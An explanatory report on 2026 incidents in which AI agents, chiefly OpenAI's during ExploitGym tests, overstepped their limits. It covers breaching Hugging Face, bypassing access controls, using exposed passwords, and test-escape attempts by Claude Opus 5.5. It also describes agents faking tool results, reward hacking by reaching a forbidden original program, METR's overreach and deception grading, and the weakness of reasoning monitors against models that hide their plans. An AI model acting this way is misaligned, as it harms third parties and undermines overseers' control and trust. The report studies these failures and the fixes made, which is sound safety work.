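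The next day, OpenAI said that its agents had also interacted with American government websites in unexpected ways. They had collected census data and public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission, and OpenAI found no sign that they had compromised either site. But the research lab Transluce reported that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack a website of the Education Department's civil rights office.

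OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations by 26 September, according to Tom's Guide. It notifies anyone whose website or security its models may have affected, so the figure is not a count of break-ins. Some agents had bypassed access controls or used exposed passwords, while others had turned public wiki pages into message boards that someone later had to clean up. The review was still under way, so the total was likely to rise.

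The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Probe Tens Of Thousands Of AI Model Security Incidents* relays a much larger number from unnamed sources who spoke to Axios. They claimed that the two companies and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of problematic actions, most of them not known to have caused harm. Such a total is possible even if misconduct is rare. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape its test environment in 1.5% of runs designed so that it could not finish the task any other way. At that rate, about 670,000 runs would produce 10,000 attempts. But ordinary tasks seldom put an agent in that position, so the 1.5% does not apply to everyday use.

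### METR's incident database

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes only cases in which an agent clearly acted against the user's intention, and it excludes tests designed to provoke misconduct. It grades each case for overreach, defined as how far the agent knowingly went beyond the scope the user intended, and for deception, defined as the steps the agent took to avoid detection or hide evidence (METR, 2026).

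In June 2026, before the Hugging Face intrusion, the database contained 44 incidents:

| Source | Incidents |
|---|---|
| METR's own tests | 18 |
| Anthropic's system cards | 21 |
| An OpenAI blog post | 3 |
| Companies that reported anonymously | 2 |

METR believes that most of the 24 incidents from Anthropic's and OpenAI's publications happened in real use. Anthropic's large share probably reflects how much it publishes and does not show that its models misbehave more often. The total also depends on METR's choices, because METR found more than 100 successful cheating attempts in its own tests but included only those it considered most interesting.

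Of the 44 incidents, 25 combined overreach with deception, and five involved steps that could have fooled a user who looked more closely. No agent in these incidents effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its records, so METR concluded that routine monitoring could have caught them all. The faked tool results in July came closer to defeating such monitoring, although the records still showed the agents' preparations for them.

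### Misaligned conduct or poor access control?

Critics in the industry attribute many of these events to the companies' poor security. OpenAI concluded that the Hugging Face intrusion was as much a failure of alignment as of security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a policy research group, places the incidents at Level 2 on its five-level scale for loss of control, which starts at 0.

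The evidence from the Hugging Face case supports OpenAI's view, because weak isolation can't explain why agents attacked a company that many of them knew to be off limits. Better isolation would still have protected Hugging Face whatever the agents tried to do, and OpenAI kept running the tests after its staff had seen agents misuse the server. For the misconfigured tests, there is a strong case that access control was poor, but whether the agents' conduct was misaligned depends on what they took their targets to be. Anthropic, Google and Meta could help settle this by letting outside researchers read the agents' reasoning.

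OpenAI also repeated ExploitGym with the harness and standing instructions of Codex, its programming product. In preliminary results, the models' tendency to compromise systems outside the task fell to less than 1% of its earlier level. This suggests that the agents' conduct depends heavily on their setting. But OpenAI changed the harness and the instructions together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed.

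A better test would use a simulation with the same escape route every time and vary one thing at a time, such as whether the instructions forbid leaving or whether the task has a solution. If agents stayed inside whenever the instructions were clear, the main problems would be unclear instructions and weak barriers. If they left even when the instructions forbade it and an honest solution existed, the main problem would be what they had learned. AISI's simulated test of GPT-6 Astra was a start. Clearer instructions made attacks on outside targets rarer but didn't end them.

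OpenAI found in its training records that agents increasingly probed systems outside their tasks over one of the training runs behind the research model, and that training had sometimes rewarded them for it. In one exercise, an agent that had to recreate a program without seeing the original found a way to reach the original, copied it and received the reward. This is good evidence that training strengthened the behaviour, but it comes from OpenAI alone, because METR's investigation did not cover training. The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to investigate the motives behind serious incidents and how training and deployment produced them, ideally using independent researchers.

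People close to the case disagree about how much it matters. Some OpenAI staff reportedly consider it a one-off. One of the outside investigators, writing in a personal capacity on Planned Obsolescence, calls it "a major warning shot" that might be the last. The Medicare case and the earlier message boards are evidence that it was not a one-off, since OpenAI's agents overstepped their limits there too, but none of those incidents approached the Hugging Face attack in scale.

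### What developers changed or paused

OpenAI stopped its ExploitGym tests on 20 July and ended all training and use of the research model on 25 July. It now runs high-risk code from its models in isolated virtual machines behind two separate layers of network controls, and has removed the package server from that environment. It also extended automated monitoring of agents' written reasoning to the training and testing of its leading models.

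OpenAI says this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing, but OpenAI designed the monitoring knowing what had happened. The monitoring would work less well on a model that left its plans out of its reasoning.

An alert also helps only if someone acts on it, and in June OpenAI's staff let the run continue. The new rules give the responsible teams 30 minutes after receiving a serious alert to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This is probably the change that would have mattered most on 27 June.

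The further discoveries in September led to broader measures. On 26 September, OpenAI announced that it was pausing the training of its most capable models until it had stronger safeguards. Two days later, it delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because its researchers were concerned about the model's unauthorised behaviour. Anthropic commissioned an outside safety organisation to examine how its models behave. By late November, OpenAI had released the GPT-6.2 models.
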